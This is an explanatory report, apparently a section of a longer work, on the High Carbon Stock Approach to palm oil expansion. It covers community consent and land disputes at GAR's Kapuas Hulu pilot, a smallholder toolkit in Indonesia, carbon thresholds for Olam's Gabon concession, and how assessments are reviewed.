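| Years since the family last cleared the plot | Plots | Carbon (tC/ha) | Side of the 35-tonne line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 0 to 10 | May plant |
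| 5 to 14 | 10 | 12.5 to 35 | May plant |
| 15 to 19 | 5 | 37.5 to 47.5 | Keep as forest |

Each year the family removes about 50 tonnes of carbon from the plot it clears, and regrowth across the whole twenty hectares replaces the same amount. The total stays at 475 tonnes, an average of about 24 tC/ha. But a map made in any one year would assign the five oldest plots, which the family would clear next, to conservation, and the company would look for planting land among the other fifteen. If the company got ten of them, the family would have five plots left and would have to return to each after five years instead of twenty.

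Real assessors go by vegetation class, not just carbon, and young regrowth may gain carbon faster than this, so the boundary could fall elsewhere in the cycle, but the pressure on villagers' farmland would be the same. The Forest Peoples Programme worried about this pressure before it had visited the pilot site. In *Palm oil development, forest carbon conservation and community rights*, it argued that the land left open to plantations was closest to the villages, so the policy gave companies a perverse incentive to press villagers for their farms.

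Colchester and colleagues proposed measuring the average carbon of the whole rotation instead of sorting its plots into separate classes. They also wanted assessors to treat the rotation as land that meets basic needs, the fifth category of High Conservation Value. The second proposal matters more, because the reason to leave the land in the example alone is that it belongs to the family and feeds them. At 24 tC/ha, the rotation holds less carbon than an average oil palm plantation, so on carbon alone a company could justify planting all of it.

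### The pilot in Kapuas Hulu

In March 2013, GAR announced its forest conservation trial at PT Kartika Prima Cipta. The concession is in Kapuas Hulu, a district of lakes and peat swamps on the upper reaches of West Kalimantan's largest river. Malay fishing villages line the river, and Dayak farmers live inland. Nearly half of the district was already protected in some way.

The Forest Peoples Programme and an Indonesian group, TUK Indonesia, sent a team there for ten days in July 2013 and five days in September. The team interviewed people in every village in the concession and missed only one hamlet. The reviewers were community advocates rather than neutral auditors, but they paid for the work themselves, went back to check disputed points, and printed GAR's objections to their draft.

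Researchers found that the company had begun acquiring land years before it had a carbon policy, and that villagers already resented its land deals when the new zones were introduced.

| Land at PT Kartika Prima Cipta, 2013 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Area of the company's location permit | about 19,000 |
| Land that villagers had surrendered | about 5,000 |
| Land planted with oil palm | 2,800 |
| Smallholdings that villagers expected | about 1,000 |
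| Smallholdings that the company intended to provide | about 600 |

The last two rows come from a disagreement about what 20 percent referred to. Villagers who gave up land were to get 20 percent back as oil palm smallholdings, which the company would manage for a cooperative. They thought this meant 20 percent of the land they surrendered, but the company meant 20 percent of the land it planted, and it could not plant peat, High Conservation Value areas or High Carbon Stock forest. Each hectare of surrendered land set aside for conservation therefore reduced the area the villagers got back.

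This was the most direct loss the carbon policy caused villagers, and a different contract would have avoided it without changing the definition of forest. If GAR had provided a fifth of the surrendered land, villagers would have received about 1,000 of the 2,800 planted hectares, or 36 percent. The company would then have absorbed the loss from its promise to its customers.

### What the company had told people

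Company staff promised jobs, smallholdings, schools, roads, piped water and better health care. They paid between about $20 and $75 a hectare for land, under the name *simpak beliung*, or "axe chippings". Villagers understood this as a token payment for the labour of clearing the land, and believed the land would return to them after 30 years. Field staff told the reviewers the payments were full compensation, and that the company could renew its hold on the core estate for up to 120 years.

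No one the team interviewed had a copy of the agreement they had signed. Staff said that handing out copies would create jealousy, because people would see that their neighbours had got different prices. Villagers also had not understood that the smallholdings would carry a debt of about $5,200 a hectare, which the cooperative was due to repay between 2016 and 2026. Members also paid for fertiliser, harvesting and transport. They complained that the company had put their plots on steep ground several kilometres away.

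The company dealt with owners one by one and did not map what each village held in common. This caused a long dispute in Kerangas, a village that had refused to release any land. In 2009 the company bought plots from people in neighbouring Mantan, but some of them lay inside the boundary of Kerangas. The company cleared and later planted these plots despite protests. By September 2013 the parties had agreed on a process for settling the dispute, and Kerangas was still asking for a survey to check whether the disputed area covered 54 hectares.

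Three villages or hamlets, Kerangas, Mensusai and Kenabak Hulu, did not want any oil palm. People in Kenabak Hulu said that company staff had visited at least 50 times to try to change their minds. The RSPO's rules allow a community to refuse, and the company did not take land by force from communities that strongly resisted, but repeated visits like these make a refusal hard to sustain.

### The carbon zones on the ground

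GAR applied the carbon zones cautiously. Local staff said they had put up signboards only on land for which the company had already paid compensation. The signs forbade clearing or burning land and collecting plants. Mantan residents said the company had pulled up oil palms on peat and replaced them with tengkawang, a native tree with oily nuts. Staff had planted 800 tengkawang seedlings to give villagers an income, but the trees did badly, partly because peat does not suit them.

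Only a few villagers knew about the zoning, and none had seen GAR's maps of the proposed areas, although the company had published them online. In Menapar, people asked the reviewers what carbon was. After they looked at the maps, an older woman said that they had given up enough land for oil palm, "let alone for this 'carbon'". Others there said that land mapped as High Carbon Stock was old regrowth they were keeping for their grandchildren.

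Farmland was already short there. Rotations in Menapar had fallen to less than five years, and on some plots ferns were growing instead of young trees. In Mantan, farmers who had once left land fallow for about ten years now returned after four or five. Rubber, oil palm and a growing population, rather than the carbon policy, had taken land out of the rotation, so villagers had little to spare for a new kind of reserve.

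People objected for different reasons. Those who had joined the oil palm scheme wanted the company to plant more, because their income depended on it. Villagers in Kenabak Hulu wanted to keep their forest but would not hand it over to a company that offered to guard it. Residents of Suhaid, a Malay village on the river, wanted the remaining forest kept so that plantation run-off would stay out of the water. So quite a lot of the support for conserving forest in Kapuas Hulu came from people who distrusted the policy.

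Rules imposed by outsiders also backfired at times. The older High Conservation Value zones had stopped some villagers from hunting, fishing and extending their fields. Some people smashed the signs. According to company staff, residents near Suhaid cleared protected land and planted rubber there in protest. Forest inside a boundary that a village does not accept is probably less safe than it looks on the map.

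### GAR's response

The reviewers gave GAR their findings in July 2013. By mid-September, the company had written a 12-page reply and given staff two days of training on consent, but nobody from the company had gone to the villages to check the complaints. A team from GAR, The Forest Trust, Greenpeace and a partner organisation visited four places with local officials in October. Colchester and colleagues thought the meetings were too formal for people to speak freely.

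GAR disputed some of the findings. It said it had explained the project at every level from district to hamlet in 2007, and that it checked boundaries with neighbours and village heads when it measured land. But its account of those meetings concerns the benefits of plantations and does not show that people knew they could refuse. By January 2014 the company had verbally promised to stop pressing the villages that had said no, and had begun a programme to settle the land conflicts.

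The RSPO later upheld a complaint from the Forest Peoples Programme about GAR's operations. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the company lacked required permits and adequate High Conservation Value assessments, and had not obtained the communities' full consent to use their land for oil palm. GAR had halted all clearing in 18 concessions from 3 November 2014. Because the ruling concerned older RSPO standards rather than the carbon method, it supports the reviewers' view that most of the trouble at Kartika Prima Cipta began with how the company acquired the land.

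### Can tonnes of carbon express what land is worth?

Cheyns and colleagues object more fundamentally to describing land by its carbon, its patch size and its distance from other patches, because this makes areas that score alike interchangeable. A company can then exchange one for the other. To a villager, the place where her grandparents are buried or the fruit garden her father planted is not interchangeable with a similar hectare across the river.

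The study draws on a French school of sociology that examines how people with different values settle disagreements. They may appeal to a principle, such as fair access to land, bargain to balance their interests, or start from attachments to a place they share. Cheyns and colleagues argue that the High Carbon Stock Approach lets villagers take part mainly as bargainers, so they have to restate their memories and habits as interests before anyone will take account of them.

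To claim land under the High Carbon Stock Approach, a village has to produce a map with coordinates, although people may know a boundary by a tree, a grave or a bend in a stream. It also has to estimate how many hectares it will need in future, although Dayak farmers measure a farm by its yield and the seed needed to sow it. Version 2.0 of the toolkit discusses "alternative livelihoods" and packages of benefits for communities that give up some uses of their land. A Greenpeace representative mentioned buffalo farming schemes in Indonesia that were meant to replace wild meat.

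The study's evidence is stronger on the people who designed the method than on the villagers. The researchers did no fieldwork in villages themselves. Between 2013 and 2016 they held 13 interviews: four each with Greenpeace and The Forest Trust, two with GAR, two with its Liberian affiliate and one with the Forest Peoples Programme. They also compared versions of the toolkit. Their quotes from villagers come from the Forest Peoples Programme's reports, including the review of Kapuas Hulu.

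Those same villagers often argued in hectares and prices. People in Mantan had begun to ask for $100 to $200 a hectare once they realised that the price was negotiable. Kerangas wanted an accurate survey, and the lack of a village map had hurt it. Measurement can protect a community or misrepresent it, depending largely on who draws the map and whether the village can still refuse once it is finished. Sacred sites support the study's argument better, because no payment or other land can replace them.

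### Consent and mapping as the reply

Defenders of the method can point to version 2.0, under which villagers map their own land and assessors lay this map over the vegetation map. Community land, including fallows where trees have grown back, then counts neither as High Carbon Stock forest nor as land for planting, unless the community negotiates something different. If a community refuses consent, the company should leave the area out of both its plantation and its conservation plans.

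This answers most of the complaint from Menapar, at least on paper. But villagers still have no part in drawing the vegetation map. A project manager at The Forest Trust told Cheyns and colleagues that this was very technical work, and that local people "just need to know what is going on". Leaving them out seems a mistake, because the method has trouble telling gardens from forest, and the people who planted the gardens could point them out.

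Mapping proved difficult in Kapuas Hulu too. The Forest Trust took on the mapping after the review, but communities did not trust it. Some feared that being mapped would put them inside the concession. Government officials also resisted, because they had their own view of the villagers' rights. In late 2014 officials mapped some villages to comply with a new law, but residents did not consider the process participatory. Communities that opposed the concession eventually made maps with independent groups and used these to assert their rights against it.

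Cheyns and colleagues conclude that consent cannot make up for such unequal power. The state has usually licensed the land before a company arrives to negotiate, and a poor family may have few other ways to earn money. They also cite the Forest Peoples Programme's argument that governments should give more land to small farmers instead of to large concessions. The High Carbon Stock Approach can't settle that dispute, because it is used to decide what a company may clear once it has a concession.

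### The fourteen social requirements

In 2017 the membership body that governed the method adopted 14 social requirements. HCSA's *Social Requirements FAQs* says they are meant to ensure respect for human rights and protect livelihoods when companies plan land use. Forest Peoples Programme's *High Carbon Stock Approach finalises its Social Requirements* later announced the final set and a guide to applying it, and stressed that the requirements are mandatory for anyone using the method.

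The thirteenth deals with existing plantations, such as Kartika Prima Cipta, which already existed when GAR introduced its carbon zones. If applying the method changes how people can use land there, the company must assess the effects on them, then negotiate with local people to secure their rights, livelihoods, food supply and cultural values. The original guidance covered this only partially.

Musim Mas, one of the growers that had backed HCS+, agreed to test the requirement with the Forest Peoples Programme in 2021. The company chose the site, its RSPO-certified subsidiary PT Unggul Lestari in Central Kalimantan. The trial consisted of a review of company documents and a visit to the communities.

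HCSA reports that both parts led to the conclusion that the company had not obtained adequate consent before it began acquiring land. Its early meetings had left out some affected communities. It had not told people that they could give or withhold consent collectively, and had relied on its legal permits and on deals with individual landowners. GAR had done much the same in Kapuas Hulu, which suggests that this way of acquiring land was common in the industry, not limited to one badly run estate.

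The trial also showed that documents alone would not have given an adequate picture of the company's past conduct, so the trial report recommends a field visit every time. It also calls for independent assessors who know the region and its languages and have access to all the company's internal papers. PT Unggul Lestari had passed its RSPO audits, so a buyer who relied on the certificate would not have known about the problem.

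Requirement 13 can only partly repair such damage. Consent means little unless villagers give it before the decision, and at an established plantation the palms are already planted. A company can still return land, renegotiate contracts or pay compensation, but villagers can no longer refuse the plantation.

### A toolkit for small farmers

The requirements protect villagers from a company that uses the method, but they do not help a farmer who grows oil palm on her own land and wants to show a buyer that she has not cleared forest for it. Small farmers manage 6.72 million hectares of oil palm in Indonesia and produce about 40 percent of its palm oil, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia's oil palm smallholders get a boost in bid for sustainability* (2024). Few of these farmers could pay for a full assessment with a remote sensing expert and registered practitioners.

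The Indonesian oil palm smallholders' union, SPKS, led trials of a simpler version of the method in West Kalimantan from 2019 to 2023. HCSA's *Smallholder Toolkit* states that the trials covered 27,000 hectares, and that the developers added lessons from work with rubber farmers in 2023. The union's secretary-general, Mansuetus Darto, said that companies often blamed small farmers for deforestation inside the companies' own concessions, and the union wanted the trials to show that its members could meet a standard that many companies avoided.

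The partners launched the toolkit in Jakarta on 24 June 2024. A village works through it in six steps and gives or withholds its consent at each one. The process begins with meetings about what it involves and what the village might gain. Residents then map all the forest and other land cover on village land, and identify which areas are High Carbon Stock forest or have High Conservation Value. It ends with a plan for conservation and land use. A village might decide to protect all of this forest, set penalties for anyone who breaks customary rules, and grow mixed tree crops elsewhere. HCSA's *Indonesian Smallholders show they can be Deforestation-Free and Access Global Markets* (2024) adds that the toolkit includes methods for monitoring the forest afterwards.

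Residents now make the map themselves, with help from local organisations, and can record ancestral land as one of its values. This is a considerable change from Kapuas Hulu, where villagers had not seen the company's map. Under the method, they still divide their land into forest to protect and land to use, so farmers who rotate their fields have to decide where the rotation ends.

During the trials, villagers identified 2,727 hectares of ancestral forest that they thought needed protection, about a tenth of the trial area. They mapped and drew up management plans for 364 hectares of it, or 13 percent. Tirza Pandelaki, who runs the Farmers for Forest Protection Foundation (4F), took this as proof that small farmers can produce without deforestation. The figures show that villagers can carry out the process, but not how much forest would have disappeared without it. Dayak communities in the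 area say they have for generations fined people for cutting protected trees, so some of the forest might have survived anyway.

Access to the European market was a large part of the toolkit's appeal. An EU law adopted in 2023 bars palm oil from land deforested after 31 December 2020. Importers must do their own checks, which no certificate or toolkit can replace, but they may use data that farmers have gathered. Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace said that the group's lawyers were confident the toolkit gave enough evidence. An EU official in Jakarta said only that it pointed farmers towards being ready. The law also requires palm oil to be produced legally, which is an obstacle for the many small farmers who lack clear title to their land.

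### Who pays when a farmer keeps forest?

SPKS has estimated what it costs to bring small farmers into certified supply chains. The figures in the table, which Mongabay reported in 2023, cover more than the toolkit. The last column applies them to a farmer with two hectares.

| Task | Estimate | Two-hectare farm |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping, data collection and tracing for legal certificates | at least $13 per hectare | $26 |
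| Training in good farming practice | up to $33 per farmer | $33 |
| Certification under the Indonesian and RSPO standards | $230 per hectare | $460 |
| **Total** | | **$519** |

Teaching a village about the standards costs another $330. Certification makes up nearly 90 percent of the farmer's total cost, so simpler forest mapping saves little unless buyers accept it in place of a certificate.

None of this includes the income that villagers give up by not planting the forest. Under Indonesian law, Darto said, these farmers could clear it for oil palm. A large company can set aside part of a concession and earn money from the rest, but a household with two hectares may see the village forest as its only chance to expand. Some farmers in the trials asked what they would get for leaving the forest standing. Others patrolled against illegal loggers, which is risky and takes time away from paid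 work.

From mid-2022, SPKS and the organisation behind the method tested incentives in West Kalimantan, while researchers from the University of Indonesia collected data in the villages. The two organisations offered training in farming practice and looked for links with banks, local government and buyers. According to HCSA's *Smallholder Forest Conservation*, the early results showed that farmers need some kind of benefit to conserve forest for the long term. The first version of the method had been designed around a company that could lose its customers, but a small farmer has much less to gain from satisfying a buyer such as Nestlé.

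SPKS set up the 4F foundation in August 2023 to raise the money. The foundation seeks grants from governments, private donors and consumer goods companies. Farmers decide whether to spend them on forest patrols, legal recognition of customary forest, processing forest products or new *tembawang* gardens. The Center for Climate and Sustainable Finance's *Farmers for Forest Fund (4F)* describes the arrangement as support in return for community protection of forest, and examines it in villages in the Sanggau and Sekadau districts. Jong reports that a New Zealand embassy fund has since given money for customary forest in both districts.

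There is some evidence that cash payments reduce forest clearing. Mongabay cites 2020 research on an Indonesian anti-poverty programme that paid poor households and had no environmental aim. Loss of forest cover fell by an average of 30 percent in the villages that took part. If families clear forest partly because they are short of money, a steady income may protect it even without a conservation contract, but grants run out and so can't provide that income indefinitely.

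Farmers' representatives have therefore asked buyers to pay more for the oil. Darto wanted a price premium from markets that demand deforestation-free products, and a government regulation that would legally protect farmers who keep their forest. The EU and its member states have committed 70 million euros to help producing countries with tracing, mapping and similar work. The money lowers the cost of proving that a farmer has kept forest, but does not replace the income the farmer could have earned by planting that land. Without a premium or a lasting payment, the village still bears much of the cost of keeping forest.

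### The farmers' foundation takes over

SPKS left the membership body in December 2023 but kept using the toolkit. It was still a named partner at the launch in June 2024, when its chairman, Sabarudin, said he hoped the toolkit would bring members fairer prices and better access to markets.

Ownership of the toolkit passed to 4F on 14 May 2026, as the membership body prepared to close. The body's executive committee had endorsed the transfer in January. HCSA (2026) says 4F now has full control over how the toolkit develops, including any future review, and that it will stay freely available in Indonesian and English. The toolkit suits only Indonesia for now, though its developers think farmers elsewhere could adapt the main ideas.

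Villagers had no part in the talks that produced the first definition of High Carbon Stock forest in 2010. Sixteen years later, a foundation created by a farmers' union can rewrite the version its members use. The foundation will also have to fund updates and persuade buyers to keep accepting that version.

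## What happens in countries that are mostly forest?

The High Carbon Stock Approach works best where forest survives in pieces, because a company can plant the land between them. Where forest covers more than 80 percent of the land, little is left to plant. In a 30,000-hectare concession that is 90 percent forest, the company could plant at most 3,000 hectares of scrub and open land, probably in scattered clearings, and would lose some of that to villages, riverbanks and peat. Patch analysis would add hardly any land, because most of the forest would be in one large block that the company must keep.

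The method's governing body calls such an area a high forest cover landscape. A concession's classification can depend on how much of the surrounding land assessors include. *No Deforestation Principle*, a presentation by Walther-Thoss for WWF, lists three options under the toolkit: a natural unit such as a watershed, a block of 50,000 or 100,000 hectares around the concession, or everything within 5 kilometres of it. If a 30,000-hectare concession is 70 percent forest and the land around it is 90 percent forest, the smaller block is 78 percent forest and the larger one 84 percent. Only the larger block would count as a high forest cover landscape.

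### Gabon and Olam

Rainforest covers about 88 percent of Gabon, in Central Africa, and the country has lost very little of it. *Reducing Carbon Emissions from Forest Conversion for Oil Palm Agriculture in Gabon* (Burton, Poulsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the government's plan to raise palm oil production from 13,000 to 280,000 tonnes a year by 2025. In 2010 the government formed a joint venture with the agribusiness Olam, whose Gabon estates later served as the test site for HCS+. The first phase was to cover 50,000 hectares. Gabon had also promised to halve its greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2025. Olam (2016) acknowledged that this depended on how the country used its forest and farmland.

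One of the concessions, Mouila Lot 2, covers 31,800 hectares of old logging land. Olam began developing it for oil palm in 2014. It planned to plant 11,500 hectares of the plains, nearly all of them forested, and to conserve the rest, including a plateau with older forest.

By 2016 Olam was promising to avoid converting High Carbon Stock forest, High Conservation Value forest and peat. The forest it planned to clear at Mouila held an average of 131 tC/ha, far above both of the thresholds then in dispute for High Carbon Stock forest, 35 and 75 tC/ha, so the company could hardly have reconciled that clearing with its pledge.

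In December 2016 Mighty Earth accused Olam of clearing rainforest for plantations in Gabon and complained to the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certification body. The two sides settled in February 2017. Olam agreed to suspend forest clearing in Gabon for a year, and Mighty Earth suspended its campaign. Both also agreed to support work on rules for farming in heavily forested countries.

### A threshold for Gabon

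Burton and colleagues calculated how much carbon Olam would release by clearing forest at Mouila Lot 2. In 2013 field teams measured every tree at least 10 centimetres thick on 30 one-hectare plots, 12,821 trees in all. The researchers combined these measurements with an airborne lidar survey to map carbon across the whole concession. They counted both the carbon in the standing trees and the growth that clearing would prevent.

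| Carbon over a 25-year planting cycle | tC/ha |
|---|---|
| In the trees the company clears | 131.1 |
| Growth that those trees would have added | + 60.3 |
| Average carbon in the oil palms | − 36.0 |
| **Net loss from each hectare cleared** | **155.4** |
| **Gain on each hectare of protected forest** | **60.3** |

Dividing 155.4 by 60.3 gives about 2.6, so the company would have to protect about 2.6 hectares of growing forest for every hectare it cleared. Olam's plan protected about 19,900 hectares of forest and cleared 10,500, a ratio of 1.9. To reach 2.6 with the same total area of forest, Olam could have cleared only about 8,400 hectares.

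In another scenario, the plan was slightly better than carbon neutral. Burton and colleagues assumed that loggers would otherwise have removed 8 percent of the carbon in the plains' trees every year, so clearing the forest would prevent much less growth. But at that rate, less than a seventh of the forest would still be growing by the last year of the cycle, which is hard to reconcile with the low intensity of logging in Gabon. They also credited Olam with all the growth on the plateau, although much of the plateau was too steep for oil palm anyway.

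The researchers recommended that the government allow plantations only in forest below a national threshold of 108 to 118 tC/ha, and that each company offset its remaining emissions by protecting other forest. The lower figure came from Mouila, and the upper one came from a national inventory and matched the average for secondary forest. A company clearing forest at 118 tC/ha would need to protect 2.4 hectares for each hectare it cleared. It would need to protect less if the forest it cleared held less carbon, which would give it a reason to choose that forest.

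These figures are much higher than those for Borneo because Gabon's logged forest still has many large trees. In Kalimantan, a threshold of 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare separated scrub from recovering forest. Even the logged forest that Olam wanted to clear for planting in Gabon held more than twice as much carbon as Kalimantan's young regenerating forest. The same threshold in Gabon would rule out clearing nearly all forest, degraded or not.

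That does not make 118 tC/ha a better dividing line between forest and degraded land. Oil palms hold about the same amount of carbon in both countries, so replacing a forest of 118 tC/ha still causes a large loss. Burton and colleagues accepted this, but argued that heavily forested countries might need exceptions for economic reasons. Olam's Gabon subsidiary paid for the fieldwork and the lidar survey, and two of the seven authors worked for the company. The study did not present Olam's emissions favorably, but its recommended threshold would have allowed companies to clear much denser forest than either Southeast Asian method did.

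The threshold also leaves out wildlife. Poulsen said in Mongabay's *Forest conservation can offset emissions from palm oil expansion in Africa* (2016) that the study considered only forest carbon and that the plan would need strict government enforcement.

### Was there really nowhere to plant?

The same study found about 95,000 hectares of savannah and shrubland suitable for oil palm, and estimated that Gabon needed only 50,000 to 70,000 hectares to meet its target. On these figures, the country could have met its target without clearing any forest. But the estimate of land needed implies a yield of 4 to 5.6 tonnes of oil per hectare. Studies from neighbouring Cameroon reported 1 to 2 tonnes per hectare. At those yields, this land would produce at most 190,000 tonnes, about two-thirds of the target.

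In *An assessment of high carbon stock and high conservation value approaches*, Austin, Lee, Clark and colleagues (2017) looked for suitable land across Gabon. They used existing plantation permits in Gabon and its neighbours to predict where companies would want to plant, then excluded land with too much carbon or with high conservation value.

| | Limit of 75 tC/ha | Limit of 118 tC/ha |
|---|---|---|
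| Share of Gabon below the limit | 13% | 20% |
| Suitable or moderately suitable land below the limit | 2.7 million ha | 3.9 million ha |
| The same, without High Conservation Value areas | 1.2 million ha | 1.7 million ha |

Producing 280,000 tonnes of oil at Cameroon's yields would take 140,000 to 280,000 hectares, well within either total. A later government goal of a million tonnes a year would take 500,000 to a million hectares. On this evidence, even a country that is 88 percent forest has room for a palm oil industry under a fairly strict rule.

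The real figure is probably lower, though. The map left out the three High Conservation Value categories that concern local people's needs. It had a resolution of one square kilometre, and other crops would compete for the same land. Young regenerating forest can also hold less than 75 tC/ha, so the High Carbon Stock Approach would rule out some land that the map counts as available.

Moving plantations to savannah also threatens biodiversity. Austin and colleagues found that forest above 75 tC/ha contained only 34 percent of the land where species with small ranges live, and 43 percent of rare habitats. Many of these areas and habitats are in grassland and wetland, which a promise to protect forest does not cover.

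Neither study helps a company with a forested concession, because the High Carbon Stock Approach offers no way to exchange it for savannah elsewhere. Much of Gabon's difficulty therefore comes from where the government grants concessions, which a different carbon threshold would not fix.

### The decision of June 2018

The method's Steering Group had a working group on the problem in 2017. On 14 June 2018, the Steering Group announced that it would not alter the toolkit or the decision tree for high forest cover landscapes. HCSA (2018) said that allowing deforestation there would be incompatible with a "No Deforestation" commitment and would make the method less credible.

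The Steering Group acknowledged that some communities had already agreed to plantations and were waiting for them. It promised to look for alternatives to industrial plantations, test them in pilot projects and find money for them, but set no budget or date. It also admitted that its decision might shift clearing to other places or to companies that did not use the method, and said it might reconsider if that happened.

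The one exception was for existing projects known as "legacy cases". After a review, a company might be allowed to clear a limited area of young regenerating forest if the affected communities agreed. The company had to have legal rights to the land and a written agreement with the communities dating from April 2015 or earlier. It also had to stop all clearing while it waited for a decision.

The exception would have been little help to an estate like Mouila Lot 2. Burton and colleagues describe the forest on its plains as maturing okoumé, a large timber tree, with far more carbon than young regenerating forest in Kalimantan. If assessors had classed this forest as low density or denser, Olam could not have cleared it even as a legacy case.

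Companies had until 30 June 2019 to apply. Four did, but none received permission to clear forest under the exception. Two withdrew, and reviewers rejected a third before the full review, according to RSPO's *No Deforestation Joint Steering Group (NDJSG) Call 7 Meeting notes* (2022). The fourth had a full review between May and September 2021, in which an independent consultant checked the company's documents and visited the site. HCSA's *Legacy Cases* reports that the company did not meet the requirements, so HCSA refused permission and closed the process in May 2022.

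### The RSPO's missing procedure

The RSPO took a different course in November 2018, when its members voted to require the High Carbon Stock Approach for new plantings. The new standard included a commitment to a separate procedure for high forest cover landscapes within "high forest cover countries". These are countries with more than 60 percent forest and less than 1 percent oil palm, where deforestation has been low and the palm oil industry is starting to expand. Walther-Thoss lists seven: Gabon, Liberia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Republic of Congo, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Myanmar. The procedure would cover legacy cases and development by Indigenous peoples and local communities.

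The RSPO and HCSA set up a joint steering group to write it, whose members included Olam, GAR, Greenpeace and the Forest Peoples Programme. Governments were already impatient by the group's first meeting, in April 2019. RSPO's *No Deforestation Joint Steering Group (NDJSG) 1st Physical Meeting Minutes of Meeting* (2019) record concern from a Gabonese minister and pressure from Liberia. Small farmers in Solomon Islands could not get certified until the group had finished. RSPO staff warned that without a solution, these countries would turn to charcoal or to crops grown with fewer safeguards.

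The group could not agree whether the procedure should allow any deforestation. Some members recalled that the RSPO had meant to allow a limited amount where it would reduce poverty. HCSA would not change its threshold for any country. In November 2020, one member suggested trying a procedure without deforestation for two years and returning to the question if it did not benefit communities (*Call 4 Meeting notes*, 2020).

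Members also disagreed about who would use the procedure. In April 2020 the group had said it was for communities, not large corporate development. Seven months later members were still discussing whether a company could help a community plant oil palm, or even develop and manage the whole plantation for it. This mattered because companies might use communities as a front for their own expansion, a risk African governments and campaigners were already discussing.

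The group's *Call 1 Meeting notes* (2019) state that it would develop a procedure only where Indigenous peoples and local communities had asked for one. Preparing a questionnaire, sending it out and collecting the replies took more than two years. By April 2022, 35 of 175 recipients had answered, and 69 percent of those who replied wanted an adapted procedure. This was not a clear mandate from the communities, because the recipients also included companies, government agencies and campaign groups.

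Even the rules for legacy cases stalled. Some members wanted to exclude companies that had cleared protected land in the past. The *Call 6 Meeting notes* (2021) record RSPO staff's objection that this would leave an "extremely small" number of eligible growers, because most companies in these countries had cleared High Carbon Stock forest before joining the RSPO. The group missed its 31 December 2020 deadline for settling its main disagreements. It later struggled to fill its seats, and RSPO's *Call for Urgent Nominations to the No Deforestation Joint Steering Group (NDJSG)* made the group's ninth meeting, planned for April 2023, conditional on every sector being represented.

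RSPO members adopted their next standard in November 2024, but it still didn't include the procedure. "Six years have passed and that hasn't happened," the RSPO's standards director, Yen Hun Sung, said in Dialogue Earth's *New palm oil standards raise deforestation concerns*. According to Rainforest Action Network's *RAN Responds to the RSPO's Revised Certification Standard*, the RSPO still intended to write the procedure. But by May 2026, its partner HCSA was preparing to close.

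The 2024 standard also changed the definition of High Carbon Stock forest, partly because of difficulties in countries such as Gabon and Liberia. The definition now compares the carbon that clearing would release with the carbon that the new development area could gain over one planting cycle. For Mouila Lot 2, the result depends on which gains a company may count. By Burton and colleagues' figures, clearing the forest would release 1.29 million tonnes of carbon from the trees above ground, and the palms would store 0.42 million tonnes, so the forest would qualify for protection. If Olam could also count the 1.20 million tonnes that its protected forest would gain, the total gain would exceed the loss and it could clear all 10,500 hectares.

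### Who should pay for keeping the forest?

Producer countries argue that a uniform rule penalizes those that cleared the least. Indonesia and Malaysia built their industries largely before "no deforestation" pledges existed, and their companies still earn money from that land. A country that kept its forest must forgo the same income. The head of the Malaysian palm oil company SD Guthrie said in Eco-Business' *SD Guthrie chief calls out 'no palm oil' hypocrisy* that poorer countries should be free to use their natural resources, "even if that means losing some forest". Otherwise, he argued, rich countries with less than 50 percent forest cover should plant trees or pay poorer countries to keep their forest.

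He speaks for an industry that would profit from looser rules, but the complaint about fairness is strong. The Steering Group itself recognised that governments and communities expected development, but offered them alternatives that did not yet exist. Fairness is a weaker argument for clearing forest in Gabon, where there seems to be enough other land to meet the government's original target.

Campaigners answer that an exception would do the most damage in these countries. Austin and colleagues estimate that intact forest covers 41 percent of Gabon's land and holds 47 percent of its forest carbon. The research in Sabah suggested that a full set of large mammals needs thousands of hectares of connected forest, which few of Borneo's plantation districts still have. Rainforest Action Network also doubted that the RSPO could protect communities from companies moving into remote regions, because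 the RSPO had for years not produced the safeguards it had promised. Campaigners could point to Liberia, where Golden Veroleum had cleared forest without the full consent of the people who held rights to it.

Exceptions are also hard to limit. In 2020 the joint group considered treating Indonesia's Papuan provinces as a high forest cover country because they share an island with Papua New Guinea, but it rejected the idea (*Call 3 Meeting notes*, 2020). Letting companies offset clearing with protected forest carries a similar risk. Austin and colleagues warn that governments could grant needlessly large concessions so that companies have more forest to count.

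Paying countries to keep their forest would address the complaint about fairness without making an exception for them, but the payments so far have been small. According to Gagné's profile of land tenure in Gabon, in 2021 the country became the first in Africa to be paid for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest damage. Norway paid $17 million out of a possible $150 million. That is about 72 cents for each of Gabon's 23.5 million hectares of rainforest, and the full amount would be about $6.40 a hectare.

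## Who checks the map, and what follows a breach?

The company that wants to plant a concession hires the assessors who decide how much of it is forest. Since November 2017, they have had to identify High Carbon Stock forest and High Conservation Values in one combined assessment, under a lead assessor licensed by the HCV Resource Network. The network's licensing scheme also reviews the finished report.

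### From commission to approval

A company has to meet four conditions before the full assessment. It must commit to environmental and social safeguards, stop clearing land, hold a legal right to the area or permission to explore it, and begin a consent process with the communities. The assessors ask for an explanation of each, with any available evidence. The *Guidance for using the HCV-HCSA assessment report template* does not require them to confirm that the company obeys the law or that its land permit is genuine, but they must report any concerns that villagers or others raise.

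The team's report may run to 75 pages of text, but the accompanying files are probably more useful to a reviewer. They include satellite images sharp enough for someone else to repeat the analysis, the raw measurements from every forest plot, and a digital map for each step of the decision tree. A reviewer can use them to check whether a stand really is scrub, or whether a patch is more than 200 metres from the nearest large block.

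A quality panel then evaluates the report, giving particular weight to a few sections, including the four conditions, the scoping study and the boundaries of the study area. The cover page has spaces for two resubmission dates, so assessors evidently get a chance to correct a weak report.

This system replaced the High Carbon Stock Approach's (HCSA's) own peer reviews for assessments that began after the HCV Resource Network published its manual. But HCSA kept a quality review process and introduced a pass-fail template for it on 15 April 2024.

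The assessor's client is the company, which is an obvious weakness. Every patch the assessor maps as forest is land the client may be unable to plant, and an assessor who finds a lot of it may worry about the next contract. The licence partly counteracts this, because an assessor who wants to keep working must also satisfy the reviewers. Assessors must also present their results to the communities, and ask representatives of communities and campaign groups what they think of the company's consent process. But a villager without the satellite data can't easily tell whether an analyst has drawn the edge of the young forest correctly, so checking the forest map falls mainly to the reviewers.

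The quality panel's review also ends before the company makes its final decisions. The company and the communities draw up the Integrated Conservation and Land Use Plan after the assessment, and the manual says this work is not part of the assessors' job. The panel therefore approves a survey of the land, but not the boundaries the company adopts or how it treats them.

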